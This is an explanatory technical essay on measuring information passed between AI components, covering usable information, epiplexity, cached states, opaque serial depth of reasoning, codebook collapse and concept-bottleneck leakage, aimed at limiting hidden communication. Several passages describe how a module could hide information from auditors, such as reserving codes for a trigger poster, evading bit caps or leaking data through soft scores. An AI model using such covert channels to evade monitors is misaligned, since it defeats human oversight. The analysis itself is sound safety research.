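By this measure, the planning module gained no information from 1,080 binary digits, because conditional entropy depends on which values are still possible, however hard they are to find. The smaller prime factor of 8,051 can only be 83, and a 617-digit number determines its prime factors just as completely. Shannon information therefore measures uncertainty for an observer with unlimited computing power, who would have known the primes as soon as the number arrived.

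### What the cap still guarantees

The count of messages still limits a receiver with an ordinary computer. Write the planning module's final state as

y = g(x, r, m)

where x is the shared input, r stands for the module's own random numbers and m is the message. With x and r fixed, only m can vary, so the module ends in one of at most N states. After T messages, there are at most N^T. This holds however much computation went into choosing the message.

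A limit on message length also limits how much work the message can save. Without the message, a receiver could run its computation g on every possible message m and check the results, provided it can recognize a right answer. In factoring, for example, it can check an answer by multiplying. For such problems, a 10-bit hint saves at most a factor of about 1,000, plus the time spent checking. A 72-bit hint can save far more, since 2^72 attempts at a billion per second would take about 150,000 years.

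A receiver that can't check answers can still pick a message at random, as in the earlier guessing argument. So a one-bit answer to a very hard yes/no question at most doubles the receiver's chance of being right. This cap applies even if the receiver values that doubling a great deal.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with one that has a restricted set of prediction rules, V. Each rule f takes an observation a and gives a probability f(b|a) to every possible value b of the target. The rules must include the option of ignoring the observation. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best permitted rule:

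H_V(B|A) = min over f in V of the average of log2(1/f(b|a))

Usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty:

I_V(A → B) = H_V(B) − H_V(B|A)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed and the target is whether they match. Each of the observer's rules can read only one coin.

- One coin says nothing about whether the two match, so the usable information is 0 bits. The Shannon information is 1 bit, because the two coins together settle the question.
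- If a helper compares the coins and writes down the answer, the observer can read that instead, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

Usable information can exceed the bit cap. Suppose the receiver holds a random 10-bit number that the sender encrypted with one of two equally likely ciphers, and the receiver has time to run only one of the two decoders. A one-bit message identifying the cipher lets the receiver choose the right decoder and recover all 10 bits.

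- With the message, the receiver runs the right decoder and has no uncertainty left.
- Without it, the receiver picks a decoder and is right half the time. Its best prediction gives probability 1/2 to the decoder's output and spreads the rest over the other 1,023 values. The surprise is 1 bit when the decoder was right and 11 bits when it was wrong, so the average is 6 bits.

One transmitted bit therefore provides about 6 usable bits. A receiver with time to run both decoders would have narrowed the candidates to two before the message, and would gain only 1 bit from it. In both cases, the message doubles the chance of a correct guess, from 1/2 to 1, so the limit on guessing still holds even though the limit in bits does not.

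Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA encryption with a known public key. With unlimited computation, anyone could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same Shannon information about, say, the topic of the message. A language-processing program can predict the topic from the plain text but hardly at all from the encrypted text, so decryption increases usable information.

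They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, says instead that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The second wording seems better, because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, which decryption doesn't increase. The corresponding statement fails for this measure, but that doesn't affect the proof of the bit cap.

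A blog post by lydianottingham objects that such examples ignore the information needed to find the processing function. This is right when the function contains a fact that the observer lacks, such as the mean of a distribution, because a message stating that fact also carries Shannon information. The objection doesn't apply to the RSA example, because the public key already determines the private key.

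### Epiplexity

Usable information needs a target to predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead measure how much structure a limited observer can extract from data when nobody has specified a task. Take all programs P that assign probabilities to the data D within a time limit T, and choose the one with the smallest total

|P| + average of log2(1/P(D))

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to describe the data using the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, which measures the patterns worth storing in a model, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

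One of their experiments closely matches the shared-input puzzle. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The first row determines the last, so the Shannon entropy that remains is zero for every rule. The models' results differed greatly:

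- Under rule 15, which gives periodic patterns, they quickly learned to predict the final row. Both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was at its maximum, and there was almost no epiplexity.
- Under rule 54, they improved slowly as training went on, which indicates high epiplexity along with some apparent randomness.

The final row would fit in one of the robot's 72-bit messages. Under rule 30, that message would add no Shannon information for a receiver with the first row, yet it would contain 64 bits that these models couldn't predict. (An ordinary program needs only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates to work them out, so the apparent randomness depends on the observer and isn't a property of the row.)

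Finzi and colleagues accept the data processing inequality as a theorem but attribute its odd consequences to the assumption of unlimited computation. They prove that a deterministic function can increase time-bounded entropy. A secure pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a string of n bits. The string has at most k bits of Shannon entropy, but nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy for any polynomial-time observer. The string's epiplexity stays close to a constant because such an observer has no pattern to learn.

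The order of the data also matters to an observer with limited computation. Two primes followed by their product are easier to predict than the product followed by the primes, although the Shannon entropy is the same. In a test on chess games, models that had to predict the moves from the final position had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity than models that saw the moves first.

Usable information is probably a better measure than epiplexity of how useful a particular message is to a receiver. The final row under rule 30 has almost no epiplexity, but it is exactly what a receiver needs if its task is to name that row. Epiplexity is more relevant when the receiver will learn from many messages and apply what it learns elsewhere.

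### Cached states in text generation

The same puzzle arises at every step with a language model's cache, which stores vectors called keys and values for later positions to read. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these vectors take up 139,264 bytes per token in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. That is 1,114,112 bits, about 62,000 times the 18-bit maximum for a token from Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144.

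For a receiver that has the text and the model's weights, the whole cache adds no Shannon information:

1. At the bottom of the network, the vector at each position depends only on the token there.
2. Each layer applies fixed weights to the vectors at that position and earlier ones. This gives the keys, the values and the vectors for the next layer, without any random numbers.
3. So the tokens and weights determine every number in the cache. Its conditional entropy is zero, and so is its conditional mutual information with anything else.

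Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They deleted the cache, recomputed everything and had each model write 30 tokens, choosing the most likely token at each step. The text was identical every time. In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent text, recomputing the keys also requires each token's position in the window, which a receiver can work out from the text.

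Without the cache, a model that writes 1,000 tokens from an empty prompt would process 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 positions instead of 1,000. The argument also depends on the receiver having the whole text, including any private document that the sender read first.

Written reasoning can greatly improve a model's answer even though it adds no information about the problem. If the model always chooses the most likely token, the prompt and weights determine the entire text, so a thousand tokens of reasoning add zero bits. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, each can add up to 18 bits, but those bits describe the random draws, not the problem. The constant-bandwidth results gave one explanation for the improvement, and another is that writing tokens lets the model carry out a longer chain of calculations.

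### Opaque serial depth

In a standard transformer, each layer reads only the output of the layer below, at the same position or earlier ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes a token and reads it back. The cache doesn't change this, because each layer's keys and values go only to the same layer at later positions. The model therefore has to write intermediate results as text to carry out a long sequential calculation.

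Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They represent the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The depth of the network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has size at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, a circuit could use a very large lookup table to compute almost any network's function at small depth.

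Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between one point that people can read, such as a written token, and the next.

Finding the smallest depth is intractable in general, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound. The algorithm starts at a readable point and follows every path through the network, ending each path when it reaches another readable point. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the largest depth among the paths that continue from there. A sum of n numbers counts as log2 n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one number remains.

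A small network with one input, two layers of four units and one output illustrates the counting. Each unit applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 1 + 1 = 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time, adds them in two rounds and applies the ReLU, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
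- The output multiplies four numbers and adds them, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the number of units per layer would add only one round to each sum.

For Gemma 3 1B, a model with 26 layers, the same method gives:

- 22 layers that attend to the last 512 tokens, at 169 steps each: 3,718.
- 4 layers that attend to the full text of 32,768 tokens, at 181 steps each: 724.
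- Reading the input token, the final normalization and scoring the next token: 19 + 17 + 12 = 48.

The total is 4,490. Doubling the length of the text would add 8. The bound is 6,206 for the model with 4 billion parameters, 8,754 for the one with 12 billion and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

These figures depend on what counts as one operation. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation. With that rule and a tighter arrangement of the circuit, they get 1,954 for the same 1B model. Figures for different models are comparable only if they are calculated under the same rules. The paper also proposes a later standard for readable points, based on natural-language tokens.

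### Tokens and continuous thoughts

The measure separates two designs that can look similar from outside. Suppose a transformer has L layers, vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens. If it reasons in readable tokens, its opaque serial depth grows in proportion to

L × (log T + log D)

In continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its final hidden state straight back into the bottom layer without choosing a token. If people can't read those states, nothing interrupts the opaque path during T_cot steps of reasoning, and the depth grows in proportion to

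L × T_cot × (log T + log D)

The table applies this to designs roughly the size of Gemma 3 1B, each run for 1,000 steps. Only the first design is the actual model.

| What passes between steps | Readable? | Bits per step, at most | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text token | Yes | 18 | 4,490 |
| 256 text tokens at once | Yes | 4,608 | about 4,500 |
| One of 512 learned codes | No | 9 | about 4.5 million |
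| A vector of 1,152 numbers, 16 bits each | No | 18,432 | about 4.5 million |

A bit cap doesn't limit how long a computation can run between readable steps. The learned codes have the lowest cap in the table, but they allow a thousand times as much opaque depth as text tokens. Readable steps can also carry many bits without making the hidden computation much longer.

Sheffield and colleagues consider a definition that would count any sufficiently narrow output as a bottleneck, whether or not people can read it. This would avoid judgments about readability, but it has a loophole. One very large pass through the network could compute thousands of bits and store them in the cache, and the next several thousand passes could output them a few at a time. Every step would stay within the bit limit, but the system might work just like one without it.

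Cached states can also add depth without adding information. Some proposed transformers run the same layers several times per token and share one cache across the repetitions, so an early repetition can read what a late one stored at a previous position. The tokens and weights still determine the whole cache, so its conditional mutual information stays at zero, but the opaque depth grows with every token. This affects how to interpret the depths that companies report. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the computation graphs of its frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. If a model shared its cache in this way, a figure for one token would be a poor guide to the depth of a whole response.

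Depth is an imperfect measure of how much a model can work out privately. It doesn't limit parallel work, and an upper bound on depth doesn't show that a trained model uses all the steps available to it. Some steps are trivial. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps come from repeatedly normalizing 16 numbers, which involves no learned weights. But complexity theorists widely believe that some problems, including certain forms of planning, have no low-depth solution of reasonable size. A low bound on depth is a real obstacle to solving those problems without readable steps.

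### DiffusionGemma

The result can also depend almost entirely on which points count as readable, as it does for DiffusionGemma, a Google model that writes 256 tokens at a time. It starts with random tokens and revises all of them in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and one vector per position, which is a probability-weighted mixture of token embeddings.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues calculated DiffusionGemma's depth under both assumptions and compared it with the depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model Google adapted to make DiffusionGemma.

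| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the intermediate states | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure assumes all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the depth to about a third. (The software also overstates the depth of models like these, which send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, because it counts a sorting step that the program later undoes.)

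To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues removed most of the detail from the vectors, keeping either the eight most likely tokens at each position or only tokens with a probability above 3 percent. Performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks held up in both cases. Even in the first steps, more than 85 percent of the tokens above the 3 percent threshold matched or resembled a token at the same or a nearby position in the final text.

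This makes the lower figure plausible, though the remaining tokens could still hold reasoning that people would miss. The restricted vectors also keep the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, which can vary almost continuously. The states may be mostly readable, but the experiment didn't limit them to a small number of bits.

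## Bits allowed and bits used

A sender often conveys far less than the cap allows. Using some messages more often than others lowers their entropy H(M), the used bits, and picking messages partly at random lowers the mutual information I(X;M) below H(M).

Suppose a module has four codes for describing a room, so its cap is 2 bits. The two quantities depend on how it uses them:

| How the sender picks a code | H(M), bits | I(X;M), bits |
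|---|---|---|
| Four equally common scenes, one code each | 2 | 2 |
| Four scenes, one code each, but one scene occurs 70 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Two equally common scenes, two codes each, with a coin toss between them | 2 | 1 |
| The same, but one scene occurs 90 percent of the time | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| A random code, whatever the scene | 2 | 0 |

The last sender uses all its codes equally often but conveys nothing, and counting how often each code occurs isn't enough to distinguish it from the first sender. For a sender that never randomizes, such as an ordinary encoder followed by a codebook lookup, the two quantities are equal, so counting codes is enough.

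### Codebook collapse

A common reason for a large gap between the cap and the used bits is codebook collapse, in which training leaves many codes unused. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, trace it to the way the encoder keeps changing during training:

1. The network processes one image. The code for that image moves towards the encoder's vector, and the encoder's weights change too.
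2. The new weights also shift the encoder's vectors for all other images, but the codes for those images stay where they were.
3. Some shifted vectors are now nearer to a different code. If no vector lands nearest to the abandoned code, it never moves again.

If this is right, processing more images per step should help, because more codes move at once. Lu and colleagues found that larger batches did improve reconstructions.

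The usual measure of collapse is perplexity, 2^H(M) with H(M) in bits, which is the number of equally common codes that would have the same entropy. The share of codes that occur at least once is a simpler measure, but it can be very misleading. If one of the robot's 512 codes occurs 90 percent of the time and the other 511 share the rest equally, all the codes are in use, but the entropy is 1.37 bits and the perplexity is only 2.6.

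In *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used 16,384 codes, so each code can carry at most 14 bits. The last column of the table converts their reported perplexities to bits.

| Training method | Codes used, % | Perplexity | Used bits per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.5 | 361 | 8.5 |
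| Moving-average updates | 14.5 | 1,862 | 10.9 |
| Online clustering | 22.2 | 1,466 | 10.5 |
| Distribution matching | 100 | 15,539 | 13.9 |

Online clustering activated more codes than moving averages did but used fewer bits because it chose among them less evenly. As a remedy, Fang and colleagues propose distribution matching, which adds a training term that moves the codebook until its mean and spread match those of the encoder's vectors, so few codes end up where no vector reaches. This reduced the reconstruction error by 18 percent compared with the standard method.

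A larger codebook doesn't help if training leaves the extra codes unused. When Fang and colleagues enlarged the standard method's codebook to 100,000 codes, the cap rose from 14 to 16.6 bits, but the bits used fell from 8.5 to 8.4. *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (2026) also found that codebook use dropped sharply in three existing methods as codebooks grew from 1,024 to 65,536 codes, though its own method kept use high.

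Other remedies move the neglected codes directly. Lu and colleagues tried two. One gives every code a small push towards each new vector, with nearby codes moving most. The other passes the whole codebook through a small trainable network, so each update shifts all the codes. With codebooks of 1,024 entries, both methods kept every code in use, while one older method used 3 percent. Some systems restart dead codes at the positions of recent encoder vectors. *DES-JEPA* (2026), a model of event sequences, used at most 10 of its codes under naive training. With a restart rule and a penalty on uneven use, it reached a perplexity of about 500 out of a possible 768, or 9.0 of 9.6 bits.

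These results suggest that collapse is now largely avoidable, though it still occurs. *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (2026) reports that one method reached a perplexity of 3,872 out of 4,096, while another activated 2,389 codes at its last stage and had a perplexity of only 699.

A penalty on uneven use can also fail when training uses soft mixtures of codes. Suppose four codes get the weights 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 for every image. The average weights are nearly equal, so the perplexity calculated from them is almost 4. But if the model makes a hard choice, using only the code with the largest weight, it picks the first code every time and the perplexity is 1. *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) found a similar mismatch between soft training and hard use, and avoided it with a penalty that pushes each image's weights towards a single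 code.

Using every code doesn't guarantee a good codebook, either. In one comparison by Lu and colleagues, each method had 64 codes. One used all of them and scored 159 on a measure of how far reconstructions differ from real images, where lower is better. Another used only 66 percent of its codes and scored 24. The first method may have conveyed many distinctions, but they were poorly suited to reconstructing faces.

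### A worked case: MemCode

A few published usage figures are often enough to put an upper bound on the bits used. *MemCode* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a long-term memory for language-model agents. The system rewrites conversations as short, self-contained facts, and an encoder turns each fact into one vector per token. The system then replaces each vector with the nearest of 1,024 codes and drops adjacent repeats. The resulting list of codes helps the agent find related facts later.

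Each code can carry up to 10 bits. Ten long conversations used 525 different codes between them. The 10 most common codes made up 39.23 percent of all assignments, the top 20 made up 54.41 percent, and the top 100 made up 91.53 percent.

For given group shares, entropy is highest when all codes within a group are equally common. A group of n codes with a total share P therefore contributes at most P × log2(n/P) bits:

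- The top 10 codes: 0.3923 × log2(10/0.3923) = 1.83 bits.
- The next 10: 0.1518 × log2(10/0.1518) = 0.92 bits.
- The next 80: 0.3712 × log2(80/0.3712) = 2.88 bits.
- The other 425: 0.0847 × log2(425/0.0847) = 1.04 bits.

The total is 6.67 bits, so the perplexity is at most 102. If we used only the top-10 and top-100 shares and allowed all 1,024 codes, the bound would be 6.85 bits. The paper also reports an average entropy of 6.00 bits within a single conversation. The entropy of the pooled conversations can't be lower than this average, so it must lie between about 6 and 6.67 bits.

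That is the entropy of one code taken alone. MemCode's retrieval relies on certain codes tending to occur in the same facts, so the codes in a list partly predict one another, and the list carries less information than the sum of their individual entropies.

None of these figures limits what the agent remembers, because MemCode also stores the text of every fact, and the model that answers questions reads that text.

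### Measuring information in neural networks

Counting works for MemCode because its codes are discrete. Mutual information is harder to use with continuous vectors. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, explain that a deterministic network with suitable activation functions can preserve every difference between its inputs, even if only as tiny variations in a layer's values. The mutual information between input and layer is then infinite if the inputs are continuous, and 12 bits in every layer, before and after training, if they are drawn from 4,096 equally likely items.

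To estimate how many bits a unit carried, researchers used to divide its range into bins and count how often its activation fell into each one. The estimate depends on the bins. Suppose four equally likely inputs give one unit the activations 0.11, 0.14, 0.62 and 0.67. Two bins split at 0.5 give an estimate of 1 bit, while bins of width 0.01 separate all four activations and give 2 bits.

- With 10 bins between 0 and 1, the inputs fall into two pairs, and the estimate is 1 bit.
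- With 20 bins, 0.62 and 0.67 separate, and the estimate is 1.5 bits.
- With 100 bins, all four separate, and the estimate is 2 bits, the true value.

This affected a dispute over a 2017 paper by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, which reported that networks first fit their data and then enter a compression phase, in which their layers lose information about the input. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found no such phase in networks with ReLU units. Both sides had used binning to estimate the information. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe evidence that the binned estimates actually tracked how tightly a network clusters inputs of the same class.

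Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided estimating mutual information by making the network discrete. They rounded each activation to one of 256 levels during training, so the later layers could use only the rounded values. A layer's state T is then a discrete function of the input X, so I(X;T) = H(T). For a small network with 12-bit inputs, they ran all 4,096 possible inputs and counted how often each state occurred.

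The exact figures supported parts of both positions. The output layer went through a compression phase with both tanh and ReLU units. Among the hidden layers, only the last one did so, and only with tanh units. The method was of limited use for larger networks. On handwritten digits, a network that narrowed to two units gave informative measurements but reached only about 90 percent accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95 percent, but in nearly all their layers the mutual information stayed at its maximum even with 8-bit activations.

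*Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) calculates exact mutual information for layers whose discrete activations are partly random, using the probabilities of their states. *InfoQ* (2025), a method for deciding how coarsely to round each layer, uses a substitute measure because mutual information can be infinite in continuous networks.

The information in discrete messages is also hard to measure when there are too many possible values to sample. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) tested the counting method on random strings of binary digits, with 1,000 samples at each length. The estimate began to fall below the true entropy at about 8 digits and levelled off at log2 1,000 = 9.97 bits, although the true entropy kept rising. By the same reasoning, a test of the robot on a million images could never show more than 19.9 bits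 per message, even if the vision module used all 72. Such an underestimate could falsely assure someone that little information gets through.

It is better to measure the entropy of each of the robot's eight codes separately and add the results. A million images give about 2,000 samples for each of a code's 512 possible values, so the sampling error is small. The sum can't be lower than the entropy of the whole message, though it may be much higher if the codes predict one another.

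### Penalizing information before quantization

Designers can train a sender to use fewer bits by penalizing the information in its messages. With a codebook, this penalty is hard to apply directly because selecting a code is a discrete step that gives no useful gradient. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) instead penalize the continuous vector Z that the encoder produces before the codebook lookup. Their agents search a simulated grid for targets. Each agent sees only a small region around it and can send its teammates one of 16 codes or stay silent.

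Let q(z|x) be the distribution of Z for input x, q(z) its overall distribution, and p(z) a fixed reference distribution. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. Averaged over inputs,

average of D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(X;Z) + D(q(z) ‖ p(z)) ≥ I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;M)

The last step follows from the data processing inequality, because the lookup computes M from Z alone. The penalty is therefore an upper bound on the information in the message, so reducing the penalty far enough must also reduce that information.

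Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, had already combined this bound with a codebook. Their sender draws Z from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the input, then picks the code nearest to Z. An input near the boundary between two codes can produce either one, as in the coin-toss rows of the first table. When they raised the penalty in a game about colours, the agents used fewer distinct signals, and categories such as yellow and orange merged.

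The penalized quantity, I(X;Z), could in principle be far larger than I(X;M), the information the message carries. Farooq and Iqbal checked this by estimating the ratio I(X;M)/I(X;Z) on held-out data after training. With 16 codes the ratio was 0.88, so the lookup discarded about an eighth of the information. The codes had an average entropy of 3.1 bits out of a possible 4, so I(X;M) was at most 3.1 bits and, if the estimated ratio is right, I(X;Z) was at most about 3.5 bits.

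The numerator of that ratio comes from an entropy-based count and the denominator from a neural network trained to estimate mutual information, so their errors may not cancel. The ratio also makes sense only if Z is partly random, because otherwise I(X;Z) would be infinite or constant, but the paper's formula for the encoder includes no noise.

A team of four agents succeeded in 38.8 percent of episodes using about 800 bits per episode, while a team that shared full observations used 2,800 bits and succeeded in 35.2 percent. But the 800 bits include only the codes sent. Silence also conveys information because it is a seventeenth option alongside the 16 codes, so each agent can convey up to log2 17 = 4.09 bits at every time step, even after training with the penalty.

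### Unused codes remain available

The number of bits a sender uses depends on the data, and codes that go unused on one dataset may be used on another. Fang and colleagues ran their ImageNet-trained models on photographs of faces. With online clustering, the share of codes in use rose from 22.2 percent on ImageNet to 33.2 percent on the faces, so at least 1,800 codes appeared on the faces that had not appeared on ImageNet. The used bits rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per code. MemCode's codebook stayed frozen throughout its tests, but the average conversation activated 217 codes on one benchmark and 420 on another, where the conversations were much longer.

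A sender can also deliberately hold codes in reserve. The vision module could use 100 codes in every test and switch to the other 412 when a particular poster comes into view. Even without such a trigger, a long test can miss rarely used codes. If none of those 412 codes appears in a million independent test codes, their combined probability is below about 3 in a million, with 95 percent confidence. At eighty codes per second, that still allows up to about 20 appearances a day. The calculation assumes that the robot's surroundings don't change.

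The only way to lower the cap is to remove codes. If the designers keep only the 100 codes that the module used, the cap drops from 9 bits to 6.64 per code, and from 72 to 53.2 for the whole message, and nothing changes on the test images. Similarly, the standard method used about 410 of its 16,384 codes on ImageNet, so deleting the rest would cut its cap from 14 bits to 8.7 per code without changing any reconstruction in that test.

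The link itself must reject the 412 numbers outside the reduced codebook. If the designers only delete entries from the vision module's own copy, the link still accepts any 9-digit binary number, and a faulty or altered module could send all 512. If the link passes on an error code in place of a rejected number, that code counts as a 101st value.

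## What the allowed bits can mean

Removing codes reduces how many distinctions a message can convey, but doesn't determine which ones. The robot's designers could cut the link to a single bit and still not know whether that bit indicates an open door or a particular person's face.

### Relabelling and counting

Suppose the designers swap codes 12 and 317 in both modules. The robot behaves as before, and every information quantity keeps its value, because entropy and mutual information depend only on the probabilities of the messages. There are 512!, or about 10^1,166, ways to shuffle the codes, and all of them give the same measurements in bits. This follows from Shannon's decision to treat meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem.

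The sender has far more freedom in choosing which inputs share a code. Suppose there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely images and the message is one bit. The sender's rule gives every image a 0 or a 1, so the number of possible rules is

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^(2^20)

This number has 315,653 digits. Each rule is a yes/no question about the image, so its answer can convey at most 1 bit. Measuring the information hardly narrows down which rule is in use. If an auditor finds that the message conveys exactly 1 bit, the rule must split the images evenly. About one rule in 1,283 does so, and the number of remaining candidates still has 315,650 digits. Specifying which question the bit answers can take 1,048,576 bits.

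### Giving each bit a name

Designers can try to choose what each part of the message means by training it on labelled examples. In a concept bottleneck model, one network, the concept predictor, scores an input from 0 to 1 on each concept in a list, such as "has wings" or "black beak". A second network, the label predictor, computes the final answer from those scores. Users can see which concepts the answer is based on and correct any that look wrong.

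In a hard concept model, the label predictor reads each concept as 0 or 1, so K concepts carry at most K bits. In a soft one, it reads the scores themselves, which can carry about 30 bits each in 32-bit format. For a commonly used set of bird photographs with 200 species and 112 concepts, the cap is 112 bits for a hard model and about 3,360 for a soft one. Identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits, so even the hard model could encode the species 14 times over. The cap therefore can't prevent the concept predictor from encoding the species instead of describing the bird.

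Researchers use the word leakage for information in the concept scores that goes beyond the concepts. Let C be the true values of the concepts, M the values that the concept predictor sends, and L the correct final label. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(L;M|C) = H(L|C) − H(L|M,C)

This is how much the message reveals about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts. It is zero if the message contains only those concepts.

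How much a model leaks depends partly on how its designers train it. In independent training, they train each network separately on the true concepts. In sequential training, they train the concept predictor first, then train the label predictor on its scores. In joint training, they train both networks together, and a weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors.

### A bit called "has wings"

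Suppose a model has to tell birds from mammals, and its only concept is "has wings", sent as a hard 0 or 1. Half the pictures show sparrows, 10 percent show bats and 40 percent show dogs. The label predictor outputs "bird" for a 1 and "mammal" for a 0.

| | Bit that follows its name | Bit trained to signal the class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrows, 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Bats, 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs, 40% | 0 | 0 |
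| Concept correct | 100% | 90% |
| Final label correct | 90% | 100% |
| Used bits | 0.97 | 1 |
| Leakage, in bits | 0 | 0.39 |

If joint training minimizes λ times the share of wrong concepts plus the share of wrong labels, the bit that follows its name has a loss of 0.1, and the bit that means "is a bird" has a loss of 0.1 × λ. Training therefore favours the "is a bird" bit for any λ below 1. That bit keeps its old name and agrees with it 90 percent of the time.

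The change becomes visible when users correct the bits. A user who sees a picture of a bat and a 0 for "has wings" will correct the bit to 1, and the model will then change its right answer, "mammal", to the wrong one. If users correct the bit for every picture, accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent.

The leakage comes from the information the bit adds about winged animals. Five in six winged animals are sparrows, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the label. Winged animals make up 60 percent of the pictures, so H(L|C) = 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, and the trained bit removes all of that uncertainty.

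### Soft scores

A soft concept score can leak information even when every concept is predicted correctly. Any score above 0.5 indicates wings, so the exact value can encode something else. A concept predictor could give species 1 a score of 0.9001, species 2 a score of 0.9002, and so on up to 0.9200 for species 200. Each score would correctly indicate wings and also identify the species.

Training is unlikely to find a scheme that tidy. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a more natural one. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so the two concepts can't separate them. But a concept predictor that recognizes a cat can score "fur" slightly above "tail", and do the reverse for a dog. The label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores, which no longer works if both are rounded to 1.

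Scores can leak information even when they aren't trained to. Margeloiu and colleagues showed in 2021 that joint training causes leakage, as *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts. Training the concept predictor first, without any information about the task, seemed like it might prevent this. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an extreme case. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Every 4 and 5 was removed from the data, so both concepts were always absent and their true values gave no information about the task.

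With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a label predictor that used the true concepts could be right only 50 percent of the time. One that used the scores reached 69 percent, even though the researchers had finished the concept predictor before they trained the label predictor. This was possible because a score varies with an image's distance from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the two get different scores even though neither is a 4. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the scores roughly preserved the direction along which the images varied most, and a classifier that used only that direction was right 86 percent of the time. Rounding the scores would presumably have stopped this leak completely, since both bits would have been 0 for every image.

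Another of their experiments measured how well a model can encode a missing concept in its scores for the others. They drew three independent numbers and set the label to 1 if at least two were positive. The concepts covered only the signs of the first two numbers, which determine the label half the time. A network given the true signs scored 0.875 on AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A jointly trained soft model with the same two concepts scored 0.999, because its two concept scores also carried information about the third number.

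### What rounding removes

Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard models on the bird photographs. They counted the concepts as correct only if all 112 were right.

| Model | All concepts correct, % | Species correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
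| Hard, each concept predicted from the image and the earlier concepts | 81.4 | 81.7 |

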